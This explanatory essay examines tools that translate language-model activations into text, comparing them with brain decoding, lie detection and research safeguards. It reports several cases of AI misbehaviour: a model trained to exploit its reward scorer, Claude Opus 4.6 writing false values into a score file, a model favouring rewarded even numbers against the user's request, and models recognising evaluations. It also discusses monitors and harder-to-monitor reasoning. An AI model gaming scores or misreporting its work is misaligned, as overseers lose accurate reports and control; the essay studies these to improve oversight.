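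LatentQA trains the second model to answer questions about activations. The training data come from conversations in which the answer is known, for instance because the assistant was instructed to talk about quantum paradoxes. Activation oracles extend this training to other tasks, such as classifying a text or predicting the words around the activation.

The wording of such questions can suggest an answer. In activation oracles that Anthropic's researchers built, rewording a question could change the scores by 10%. When asked why a model had given a particular answer about electronic locks, one oracle made up an explanation about memorable brand names.

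### Answering without the activations

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) asked in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* whether verbalizers reveal anything that the input text doesn't. They used six sets of questions from earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country uses. As a baseline, they gave the same language model the original text and the question, but no activations. The table shows the average accuracy.

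| Method | What it receives | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentQA training | Activations and a question | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | One activation and a prompt | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Baseline | The input text and a question | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The scoring favoured Patchscopes because it produced one output for each layer of the verbalizer and got credit if any output contained the answer, much like keeping the best of five pictures. When Li and colleagues used one source layer and one destination layer, its average score in Llama 3 was about 0.1.

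The trained verbalizer wasn't given the text, so its score shows that it extracted something from the activations. But it may have extracted only the country's name and supplied the currency from its own knowledge. To test this, Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary Llama 3, which also averaged 0.64. These questions therefore can't show whether the target model had retrieved the currency itself.

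### Facts that only one model knows

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people and gave each a country, a favourite food and four other traits. They trained the target model, but not the verbalizer, on the people's biographies. When the traits fitted common associations with the names, the LatentQA verbalizer gave the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the traits among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%. After the shuffle, the answers from both LatentQA and Patchscopes matched the original traits better than the ones the target had learned. With made-up names and traits, both methods scored zero on all six questions.

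The zeros might be partly due to the activations, since the facts may not have been easy to read from them. In a related experiment, a linear probe scored only 0.18 to 0.38, even though each trait had at most ten possible values.

In the reverse experiment, which gives clearer evidence, Li and colleagues taught the made-up facts to the verbalizer but not to the target, so a faithful verbalizer should have scored zero. The LatentQA verbalizer was right 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the trait, and Patchscopes 24% to 50%. Each trait had ten or fewer possible values, so some of these answers could be lucky guesses, but even the list of possible values couldn't have come from the target. Like a diffusion model, the verbalizer had filled in missing information from its own training.

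### Explanations scored by reconstruction

In May 2026 Anthropic released a method that needs no labelled questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the target model. One becomes a verbalizer *V*, which turns an activation *h* into a few short paragraphs. The other becomes a reconstructor *R*, which sees only those paragraphs and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average squared error:

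error = average of |*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))|²

variance explained = 1 − error / variance of the activations

A value of 0 means that the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means perfect recovery.

Without initial training, the verbalizer writes nonsense. The researchers first have Claude Opus 4.5 read hundreds of thousands of text fragments and guess what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each. After the verbalizer is trained on these guesses, the reconstructions explain 30% to 40% of the variance. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the verbalizer for low reconstruction error, raises this to 60% to 80%.

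The explanations don't have to be true, or even readable, to give a low reconstruction error, so the two models could in theory develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

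That meaning is often wrong in its details. One explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage didn't mention. In tests on Claude Opus 4.6, the passage supported 64% of claims about its general theme, 28% of claims about names and other entities, and 24% of claims about specific details. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. On average, removing a true claim worsened reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference wasn't consistent enough to identify the false claims.

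### Starting from false descriptions

Another experiment from 2026 tested how much the results depend on Claude's initial guesses. The researchers trained one autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way and another on deliberately false descriptions from Claude. Before reinforcement learning, the second autoencoder explained 33% of the variance, compared with 61% for the first. By the end of reinforcement learning, it explained 68%, compared with 70% for the first, but 99.3% of its claims about the text were still implausible.

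The normal autoencoder wasn't reliable either. The share of its claims that were plausible fell from 21% before reinforcement learning to 7.6% afterwards. So a good reconstruction score is almost no reason to believe the text.

One reason may be that the false descriptions were partly true. Claude usually still quoted the last words of the passage correctly, and those words matter most for reconstruction. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each normal description, which is about the last token, reached 0.67. The reconstructor might also learn to decode the errors if Claude's false statements about cooking differ consistently from its false statements about dogs.

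Reinforcement learning did remove useless material. When the researchers added a sentence to every initial description saying that Carthage must be destroyed, the verbalizer stopped repeating it within 100 training steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it couldn't help the reconstructor distinguish between activations. The experiment used one small model and relatively little training data, and larger models may behave differently.

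Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found similar problems in the four autoencoders Anthropic had released for open models. The source text contradicted or didn't support between 76% and 93% of the autoencoders' claims. For example, one passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gave Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. The last two surnames sound a little like the correct one. In three models that Lek and colleagues trained themselves, contradicted or unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate.

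The same explanations carried a lot of correct information. A language model that read only the explanation could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. Lek and colleagues also used pairs of similar sentences, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". When asked a question about one sentence, the model gave the right answer a higher probability with that sentence's explanation than with the other's, and this advantage grew early in training. The test resembles a null-signal test within a category, and the autoencoders passed it. They read details of the particular text but mix them with invented ones.

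### What auditors gained

The strongest evidence that natural language autoencoders are useful comes from cases where researchers independently confirmed what an explanation suggested. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The autoencoder's explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model were treating the user as a native speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to search for faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

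The researchers also tested explanations by editing them. In one experiment, the system prompt revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. Since the edit didn't specify which number to choose, this is good evidence that the explanation had captured something the model was using. A similar edit, which changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", worked only about half the time.

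In a more realistic test, an AI auditor had to find the hidden motive of a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in the system scoring its answers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, auditors using the new method succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs, and auditors using other tools succeeded in under 3%. The new method improved the success rate, but auditors using it still failed in most runs.

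The verbalizer in this test began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had the secret in its weights. By the standard of Li's experiments, an answer drawn from those weights would count as a failure to read the activations. An auditor who wants to find out what the model has learned may not mind, because that information came from the model itself. The source matters more if the auditor wants to find out what the model was computing at a particular moment.

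The same uncertainty affects Anthropic's measurements of whether models recognise tests. The researchers generated explanations for 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if any explanation mentioned an evaluation. They counted 26% of transcripts on problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% of ordinary chats. The low rate in chats shows that the verbalizer doesn't mention tests everywhere, but it may have learned what SWE-bench problems look like and could recognise one from the code even if the target model hadn't. Rewriting test prompts to be more realistic tended to reduce the mentions, which could happen whether the target model or the verbalizer was recognising the tests.

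### Fewer false claims

Two studies from autumn 2026 reduce false claims by changing the training. Lek and colleagues think the original objective rewards too little of what an explanation can convey. Suppose an activation points left, right, up or down with equal probability. The word "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but the average of left and right is zero, the same as the average of all four. A reconstructor that has to give a single best guess gains nothing from the word, so the verbalizer gets no reward for it.

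An alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation and has it remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either "right" or "up", the word "horizontal" now helps the reconstructor tell which. In three models, 61% to 73% of claims were still unsupported or contradicted, down from 78% to 84% under the original objective, while the explanations stayed about as informative. The new objective still doesn't reward truth directly.

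In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) explicitly reward accuracy. For the last 50 training steps, another language model checked the verbalizer's claims against the text, rewarding true ones and penalising false ones. Accuracy improved substantially with little loss elsewhere, though the verbalizer became less likely to report a concept that the researchers had added to the activations. When they used the reward throughout training, the explanations became vague, presumably because a vague claim is rarely false. The reward also covers only what the checker can verify in the text, so it could produce a verbalizer that describes the text accurately but still makes unfounded claims about the model's internal processing.

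Their evaluation partly answers Li's criticism. Qwen3-8B had to estimate a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, it did better when it read explanations of a few of its activations than when it read the document. The explanations therefore added something that the model couldn't report from the text. But the information was still in the text, and the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 extracted it far better without any activations. The verbalizer may have revealed what Qwen had already inferred, or extra training may have made the verbalizer better at inferring such things.

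Questions about causes were harder. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether an explanation could reveal that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. None of their changes made explanations better at this, and neither did training beyond the first 100 steps. They also cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which autoencoders and other activation-based tools gave no advantage over reading the transcript in predicting whether a prompt change would alter the model's behaviour.

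### Where the comparison with pictures holds

Verbalizers most resemble image reconstruction in how they handle detail. A diffusion model given only "giraffe" still has to draw a particular giraffe, just as a verbalizer that extracts only "Korean history" still has to write particular sentences. In both cases the theme is more reliable than the details, so a test that checks only the theme will overrate the method.

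Activations, unlike brain scans, are exact, so better recordings can't help a verbalizer as they might help a brain decoder. Li's reconstruction of the input text from activations shows how much of the text they preserve, so a verbalizer that invents a name may have had the right one available.

A diffusion model is developed independently of the viewer's brain, so any details it adds come from outside the viewer. But a verbalizer often starts as a copy of its target model and shares most of the target's knowledge. Its additions will therefore be right more often, which also makes them harder to detect.

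A false statement can also help the reconstructor, and the image pipelines have no equivalent of this. If the name of the wrong Korean king reliably accompanies activations about Korean kings, training can reinforce its use even though it misleads a human reader.

The biggest difference between brain decoding and verbalizers is that researchers know which picture was on the screen and can compare it with the reconstruction, but they have no such record of a model's thoughts. They can check a verbalizer's claims about the text, and the error rates above concern only those claims. A null-signal test for thoughts would keep the text the same and change the internal state, which researchers can do by steering. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came close to this when they pushed Claude's activations towards or away from the idea of being tested. As expected, the explanations mentioned tests more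 often in the first case and less often in the second. The verbalizer therefore responds to such a state when researchers add it, but this doesn't establish how often it reports the state correctly when nobody has intervened.

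## How were these results oversold as mind reading?

Researchers usually state the limits of a result in the paper, but most people hear about it from a headline, an advertisement or a company announcement, where the limits are easy to leave out. Scientists sometimes use strong language themselves, as Kamitani and Tong did in 2005 when they called their work on overlapping gratings "mind-reading". Such language does the most harm when someone relies on it to make a decision about a particular person.

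### A lie detector in court

Steven Laken founded Cephos in 2004, and it later sold lie detection by fMRI. By 2012 its website described the technology as "unbiased and scientifically validated". The validation came from laboratory studies, which an appeals court reviewed in *United States v. Lorne Semrau* (Stranch, 2012). In a typical study, volunteers pretended to steal a ring or a watch and then answered questions about it in a scanner. They usually earned a little money if their lie went undetected. Laken reported accuracies between 86% and 97%, though a 2009 study of a mock sabotage had reached only 71%.

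Federal prosecutors accused Lorne Semrau, a psychologist whose two companies provided psychiatric care in nursing homes, of billing for a more expensive service than the doctors had recorded. Semrau said he had acted in good faith, and his lawyer arranged for Laken to test him at no charge. On 30 December 2009 Semrau answered questions in two scans of about 16 minutes each. An instruction on the screen told him whether to lie or tell the truth, so the label recorded that instruction, much as in the deception probes described earlier.

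Laken judged Semrau "not deceptive" in the first scan, which concerned the billing codes, and "deceptive" in the second, which concerned charges for a test of involuntary movements. Laken attributed the second result to fatigue and repeated that scan two weeks later, in the evening and with shorter questions, and Semrau passed. In his report, Laken described such a finding as "100% accurate in determining truthfulness from a truthful person". That figure applies only to people known to be truthful, and a jury would also need to know how often a liar gets the same result.

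Laken also testified that the method had "a huge false positive problem". It labelled 60% to 70% of truthful people as liars, and in one study only 6% of truthful people passed. He used the 6% figure to discount the failed scan. But if the same figure applied to Semrau and the scans were independent, he would have had only about a 1% chance of passing two scans out of three even if he was truthful.

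The court worried that a high false positive rate could justify testing anyone repeatedly until they passed. If the test catches 86% of liars in each scan, a liar will pass at least one of two scans 26% of the time and at least one of five 53% of the time.

According to Stanford Law School's *fMRI Lie Detection Fails Its First Hearing on Reliability*, the magistrate judge accepted that fMRI lie detection was testable and that journals had published peer-reviewed studies of it, but still found it unreliable. Nobody knew its error rate outside the laboratory, and the rate would be hard to measure because only Semrau knew whether he was lying. A jury convicted him on three counts of fraud and acquitted him on nearly all the others.

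On 7 September 2012 the appeals court agreed that the trial judge was entitled to exclude the evidence. Judge Stranch noted that the volunteers in the studies were between 18 and 50, whereas Semrau was 63, and that no research covered lies about events years earlier told by someone facing prison. The test rated all of Semrau's answers together, so it couldn't identify which were true, and Laken conceded that Semrau might have lied in response to some of the most important questions. The prosecution hadn't known about the test, so Semrau could have kept a bad result to himself. Stanford Law School's *Hot News! 6th Circuit Affirms in US v. Semrau* (2012) called this the right decision given what was then known. The ruling did not settle whether a better method could detect lies.

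### Answers from people who could not move

In January 2017, Ujwal Chaudhary, Niels Birbaumer and colleagues reported in *PLOS Biology* that they had communicated with four people in a completely locked-in state. All four had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, and could no longer signal even with their eyes. The researchers asked them yes-or-no questions and measured blood oxygen in the brain with near-infrared light. They reported that a classifier identified the answers with over 70% accuracy, where chance was 50%.

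The researchers tested the classifier on questions with known answers, such as the name of a patient's spouse, then used it for questions that only the patient could answer. The patients appeared to say that they were happy. MIT Technology Review ran a headline saying that people reached through a "mind-reading device" wanted to live. One family asked a patient whether he would let his daughter marry her boyfriend, and the classifier returned "no" nine times out of ten. Repeating a question tests only whether the answers are consistent, and a classifier biased towards "no" would also give consistent answers.

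Martin Spüler, a computer scientist at the University of Tübingen, reanalysed the data and published his critique in the same journal in April 2019. He found no significant difference between the signals for "yes" and "no", and no classification better than chance. In September 2019 the German Research Foundation, which had funded the work, found Birbaumer and Chaudhary guilty of scientific misconduct. It concluded that they had not fully filmed the sessions with patients, had left out details of their analysis and had made false statements. Birbaumer contested the findings. The journal retracted the paper that December, almost three years after the patients' supposed answers had made the news. (The retraction of the 2017 study of suicidal thoughts took even longer.)

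In 2022 Chaudhary, Birbaumer and a larger team published a different kind of study in *Nature Communications*. Surgeons had implanted two 64-electrode grids in the motor cortex of one man with ALS. He learned to raise or lower the firing of his neurons to match a tone. He then used this skill to choose letters, about one a minute, and spelled out requests to his carers and messages to his family.

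Spelled sentences are much stronger evidence than yeses and noes, because any random sequence of yeses and noes looks like a set of answers, while random letters almost never form a readable sentence unless software completes the words. So at least one completely locked-in person has been able to communicate. This doesn't validate the 2017 result, which depended on a different signal and method.

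### A decoder that needed its subject's help

Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues were much more careful in their 2023 paper, *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*. Three people each listened to 16 hours of stories in an fMRI scanner. For each person, the researchers trained an encoder to predict the scan from the words. To decode a new scan, they used a language model to generate possible continuations of the text. The encoder predicted the brain response to each one, and the program kept those whose predicted responses best matched the recording.

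When one participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder produced a sentence about a woman who had not even started learning to drive. This was typical of its output. Its word error rate was 92% to 94%, barely better than the 96% for text generated without any brain data. But at 72% to 82% of the time points, its output was closer in meaning to the story than chance would predict. The decoder also recovered some of the meaning when people imagined telling a story or watched a silent film.

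Tang and colleagues tested how easily someone could use the decoder on an unwilling person. A decoder trained on other people's scans did barely better than chance. Participants could also defeat a decoder trained on their own scans by counting in sevens, naming animals or silently telling themselves a different story. The team concluded that both training and using the decoder required the person's cooperation.

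The Guardian's headline was "AI makes non-invasive mind-reading possible by turning thoughts into text", and the New York Times wrote that AI was "getting better at mind-reading". Both articles mentioned the long training. In the main experiment, the "thoughts" were a recording that the researchers played to the participants.

Some of the reassurance has since weakened. In 2025 Tang and Huth showed that they could adapt a decoder to a new person with about an hour of scanning, by aligning that person's brain responses with those of people who had done the full training. The 16-hour requirement was therefore a limit of the method. Decoding still required cooperation, since the person had to lie still and pay attention during the scan.

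### From one in a hundred to anything at all

In November 2025 Tomoyasu Horikawa published *Mind captioning* in *Science Advances*. Six people watched short videos in an fMRI scanner. From the scans, decoders predicted the features that a language model assigns to captions of those videos. A program then repeatedly replaced words in a text until the text's features matched the prediction, which produced readable descriptions of the videos. *Nature* reported that the system could "turn thoughts into text".

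To measure accuracy, Horikawa checked whether the generated text could pick out the right video from 100 candidates. It did so about half the time for videos people were watching, and up to about 40% of the time, in the best participants, for videos they were recalling. Chance was 1%, so this is an impressive result, but it is possible to estimate how much information such a score requires:

information = log₂ *N* + *P* log₂ *P* + (1 − *P*) log₂[(1 − *P*) / (*N* − 1)]

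Here *N* is the number of candidates, *P* is the accuracy, and the formula assumes that wrong guesses are spread evenly over the other candidates. With 100 candidates and 50% accuracy, it gives 2.3 bits, the same as a perfect choice among five. The captions may well contain more information than this, because wrong guesses probably favour similar videos, but the score doesn't show that every detail in a caption came from the brain. The test also depends on a list of candidates that is sure to include the right one, and no such list exists for a person's thoughts in ordinary life.

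Most of these cases follow a few patterns, and each could also occur with a language model.

| What researchers showed | What others concluded | Possible form in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| A decoder picks the right item from a list | It can read any thought | A lens finds the word researchers expected, so people trust everything else it returns |
| A decoder works on volunteers who cooperate | It works on anyone | A readout works on models with no reason to hide anything, so people trust it on models that might |
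| Groups of people differ on average | The scan gives a verdict on one person | Sets of transcripts differ on average, so people judge a single transcript |
| A signal accompanies a mental state | The signal shows what the person is thinking | A word accompanies an action, so people take it for the intention behind the action |

### Twenty-six per cent aware

Anthropic used strong mental language when it announced its two readouts in 2026. In its May post on natural language autoencoders, subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", Anthropic compares activations to neural activity and writes that they "encode Claude's thoughts". The research paper's title mentions only explanations of activations.

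The post does warn that explanations can be wrong, and that false claims about a model's reasoning are harder to catch than false claims about the text. It adds that Anthropic's researchers read explanations for their themes. Neuronpedia (2026), which hosts a public demonstration of the method, gave users a similar warning. But in one of the post's most memorable examples, Anthropic presents a single sentence from an explanation as revealing Claude's suspicions: "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

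Anthropic's post also left out caveats that the paper gives about its numbers. Anthropic wrote that, according to the autoencoders, Claude was aware of being evaluated on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark. This is the share of transcripts in which at least one of 50 explanations mentioned an evaluation. In the paper, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the choice of 50 arbitrary. They say that a score of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in an evaluation 20% of the time, and they recommend using the scores only to compare evaluations or conditions.

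A calculation shows how much the choice matters. If each explanation independently has a 0.6% chance of mentioning an evaluation, the share of transcripts with at least one mention is

1 − 0.994⁵⁰ ≈ 26%

The share would be 6% with 10 explanations per transcript and 70% with 200. Real mentions probably cluster in certain transcripts, so the true figures would vary less, but they would still depend on how many tokens the researchers sampled.

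The measure can also be too low. On the blackmail test, fewer transcripts showed awareness by this measure than in the model's own writing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this is because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long. The comparison between evaluations is more informative. The score exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never wrote that it was being tested.

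Four days after the release, the blogger Dubach (2026) wrote that the method works but that the press release skips three structural problems. According to Anthropic's post, an explanation is good if it allows an accurate reconstruction of the activation. The experiment with deliberately false descriptions in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* undermines this standard.

### Unspoken words and hidden thoughts

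*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the July 2026 paper on the Jacobian lens, also uses mental language. Gurnee and colleagues call the words that the lens returns "unspoken words" and describe the method as a window into a model's thought processes. But they state that they take no position on subjective experience, and they acknowledge in a long limitations section that they can't predict which tasks will use these representations.

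Anthropic's public post, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), goes further. It says that a word in the lens is "on its mind", meaning Claude's, and that researchers can read some of Claude's "hidden thoughts directly". When "fake" and "fictional" appear in the lens early in the blackmail scenario, the post concludes that Claude has already worked out that the situation is staged.

One of the post's main examples is an edit that replaces "France" with "China". Claude then gives Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan as the capital, language, continent and currency. Anthropic argues that because all four answers change, they must depend on one shared representation. In the paper's larger test, described earlier, such swaps failed more often than they succeeded. The four answers are genuine and show that one edit can affect several kinds of question, but a reader of the post would expect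 such edits to work far more reliably than they do.

In another example, from pre-release testing, someone asked Claude Opus 4.6 to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the file of scores instead. As it typed the false values, "manipulation" appeared in the lens. Anthropic says this reveals the model's intentions. Perhaps it does, but the word may only describe what the model was visibly doing, since changing numbers in a file to get a better score is data manipulation in the ordinary sense. One could check whether the word also appears when the model reads a log of somebody else making the same edit.

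Many readers went further and took Anthropic to be claiming that Claude is conscious, according to Bergmann's article for IBM, *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI* (2026). Bergmann explains that Anthropic actually drew an analogy between some of Claude's computations and one model of conscious thought. Yet the summary above the article says the research shows readers when they can trust language models, which Gurnee and colleagues don't claim. The title of Forrest and Caravello's law firm podcast, *Finding a precondition for consciousness*, presents a contested theory as settled. Hugging Face's *J-Space* is more careful. Its full title includes the question "Yet Another LLM Mind Reader?", and the article says the work doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

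### When mental words are justified

Some of this vocabulary has better support than the headlines about brain scans did. Anthropic asked Claude to think of a sport silently and then name it, and the lens returned "soccer" before Claude answered. The researchers then removed the direction for "soccer" and added an equally strong one for "rugby", and Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. If the lens had shown only a passive record of a choice made elsewhere, the edit should have had no effect. In this experiment, "what Claude has in mind" is a reasonable short name for something the researchers found and then edited, which changed Claude's answer.

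Gurnee and colleagues also predicted from their account that if a model reasons with representations of what it might say, changing what it would say about its conduct should change the conduct. They trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect, but did not train its behaviour in the task itself. The model became more honest in uninterrupted tasks too. When they removed the directions for 63 related words, its dishonesty score on one benchmark rose from 0.05 to 0.23, which reversed part of the improvement. Their account led to a training method that worked, which would be unlikely if the account were only a loose metaphor.

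Dehaene and Naccache would go further than Anthropic. Their theory equates consciousness with entry into the workspace, so it allows for a conscious machine, though they would still require the machine to monitor itself as well as make information widely available. Someone who accepts the theory could use mental words for Claude literally, but only about information that was actually in the workspace, and an individual lens reading can be wrong about what was there.

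Understating results can also do harm. After the scandal over the 2017 paper, people could easily have dismissed all communication with completely locked-in people, and the man with the implant would have had no way to object. With language models, ignoring imperfect readouts means relying on what the model writes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that asking a model whether it recognised a test works only if it answers honestly.

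Reading what a model writes is also becoming less informative. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards safety work that could be useful within 6 to 18 months.

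That work includes tools that translate activations into text, and Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on them. But Lindsey writes that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The update puts quotation marks around "thinking" when it describes investigations into what a model was thinking when it misbehaved, while the May post used none around Claude's thoughts.

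## Which safeguards carry over, and which do not?

Many safeguards from brain decoding each target a single failure, and these work on language models with small changes. Null models show when a score can arise without the property being tested, confound controls show when a probe relies on length or layout, cross-decoding shows when a result is confined to one set of stimuli, and null-signal tests show when a generator added detail that was not in the signal. Other safeguards apply to a whole study, such as publishing the analysis plan in advance or giving the data to a second team. How well these carry over depends on practical differences between a brain and a model.

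### When data are cheap

A neuroscientist who wants more data has to recruit more volunteers or rescan the same ones, and a second scan never reproduces the first exactly. A researcher with access to a model's weights can rerun a prompt and get the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences. The researcher can also send an identical copy of the model to another laboratory, or alter one copy and keep another as a control.

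Small samples and measurement noise therefore cause much less trouble, but statistical significance becomes easy to reach. Suppose a probe classifies 51% of 100,000 independent prompts correctly, where chance is 50%. The standard deviation under guessing is only 0.16 percentage points, so the result is more than six standard deviations above chance and *p* is below one in a billion, yet the probe is almost useless. In a small brain study with 40 trials, its accuracy would be indistinguishable from guessing.

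The size of an effect therefore matters more than its *p* value, and researchers should measure it against a suitable null, such as the score on untrained copies of the network. It also helps to decide beforehand how large an effect must be to count. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) set such a threshold before testing whether passing activations through a model's layers more than once improved its answers to maths problems. On one set of problems the gain was 6.4 percentage points, below the threshold of 8.25, so the paper lists the outcome as unclear.

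Language models are in some ways worse research subjects than people. A finding about one model may not apply to its successor, whereas what neuroscientists learned about the visual cortex in 2001 still applies to people born since. Outsiders also usually can't record activations from the strongest models, because the companies that develop them keep the weights private.

### Registering a plan

In preregistration, researchers publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before they collect the data. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and agrees to publish the result however it turns out, which removes much of the incentive to search for a positive one. Both practices make circular analysis harder, since a researcher who has named a brain region in advance can't pick the one with the best result afterwards.

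*Before the Choice* (2026) illustrates how a plan made in advance can benefit probe studies. It tested whether a model's activations before a choice already represent what comes after it. The probe had to pick the right one of six candidates in both of two paired situations, so guessing would succeed 2.8% of the time. The probe succeeded on 2.0% of 293 pairs. The plan required it to beat four baselines, but it beat only one, which scored zero. The three it failed to beat included a baseline that used only the text and the observed choice and scored 19.5%. Without a plan, a researcher might have reported only the comparison with the baseline that scored zero.

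A preregistered study can include unplanned analyses as long as it identifies them. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) lists its unplanned analyses, one of which revealed an overlap between training and test data in delphi, an automated interpretability tool.

A plan can also contain a bad test. Ni and Zou predicted that models would represent the fact behind their original answer more strongly when other agents attacked the second step of the reasoning than when they attacked the first. The prediction held in every model where they could test it. But Ni and Zou call the test uninformative because the agents attacking the second step had written that fact into the conversation, which alone could explain the result.

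The harder problem is proving that the plan came before the results. A claim to have registered a brain study before scanning began is credible because the data take months to collect. A language-model experiment may take an afternoon, so a researcher could run it, look at the result and then register. Some registrations also aren't public. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) acknowledges that its plan was frozen in a private repository without an independent timestamp. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) likewise relied on local files. Both recorded a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, but a hash can't show when someone wrote the plan.

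*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering a study for a model that doesn't exist yet. Researchers can't try out prompts on such a model beforehand, and results they get by trying many settings on one model often fail to transfer to another. The plan names the eligible model families and sets limits, such as a price or a minimum benchmark score, so that an outsider can tell which new release qualifies. A probe study would also need a rule for choosing the layer and access to the new model's activations. If the result failed to transfer, the original finding might have been false, or the two models might differ.

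### Seventy teams, one dataset

Fixing the hypothesis in advance isn't enough if researchers can still choose how to analyse the data. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams fMRI scans of 108 people making risky decisions. Each team used its usual methods to test the same nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions, and no two teams analysed the data in the same way.

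For one hypothesis, 84.3% of teams reported a significant result. For each of three others, only 5.7% did, and for the remaining five, the share was between 21.4% and 37.1%. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, out of a possible maximum of 50%. Researchers who bet on the outcome were too optimistic. Team members predicted 60% on average and outsiders predicted 69%, but the true share was at most 37.1% for eight of the nine hypotheses.

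The brain maps behind these verdicts agreed more than the verdicts did, and combining the maps produced a consensus on which regions were active. Some of the disagreement came from mistakes. For two hypotheses, seven teams produced maps that were roughly the reverse of everyone else's, and four of these teams had failed to separate the effect of a potential gain from the brain's general response to the task. But the verdicts still varied about as much when the organisers applied the same threshold and region definitions to all the maps.

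Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues conclude that preregistration would reduce researchers' freedom without preventing this variability between teams, because each team could have registered its own method. They recommend running several analyses of the same data. Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025) have since automated this in *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, running 24 typical fMRI analyses on data from 1,080 people.

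Automation is even easier with language models, where a program can vary the layer, the tokens, the type of probe and the wording of the prompts. Noël ran an analysis of this kind with 36 prompt wrappers, which reversed the apparent effect of model size. But a program covers only the choices its programmer thought of, and every version of the analysis may share the same bug. An independent team can find such errors, as Cooney and colleagues did when they noticed the mistaken threshold in a published deception probe.

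### Rules for reporting a prediction

Poldrack, Huckins and Varoquaux (2020), in *JAMA Psychiatry*, made six recommendations for prediction studies, four of which address problems discussed in earlier sections. They advised researchers not to treat a good fit to the training data as evidence of prediction, to include every step of the analysis in cross-validation, to use samples of at least several hundred observations, and to hold out larger portions of the data rather than one observation at a time. All four recommendations apply to probes, provided that researchers count separate prompts rather than repeated answers to the same prompt.

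They also recommend using more than one measure of accuracy. One deception probe described earlier had a high AUROC on false denials of knowledge but detected none of them at a strict threshold, so either figure alone would be misleading.

The remaining recommendation concerns predictions of a number, such as a city's latitude. Researchers sometimes square the correlation between the predicted and true values, but the recommended measure is

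*R*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²

where *y* is a true value, *ŷ* its prediction and *ȳ* the average of the true values. Suppose the true latitudes are 10, 20 and 30, and a probe predicts 40, 50 and 60. The correlation is a perfect 1, but *R*² is 1 − 2,700/200 = −12.5, far worse than guessing the average every time.

### A processor that runs Donkey Kong

These procedures make a result more reliable, but a reliable method can still give a poor account of how a system works. One way to check is to try the method on a system that people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) did this with a simulation of the 3,510-transistor chip in early Atari consoles. They could record or disable any transistor while the chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

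Disabling transistors one at a time imitates the study of brain damage. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game. These transistors perform simple operations, such as addition, that one game happened to need and another did not, so it would be a mistake to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor".

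Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although none of them directly controlled it. A decoder could presumably have read the brightness from them. A method that summarised activity across the whole chip recovered real signals, including the chip's clock, but these explained little about how the chip computes.

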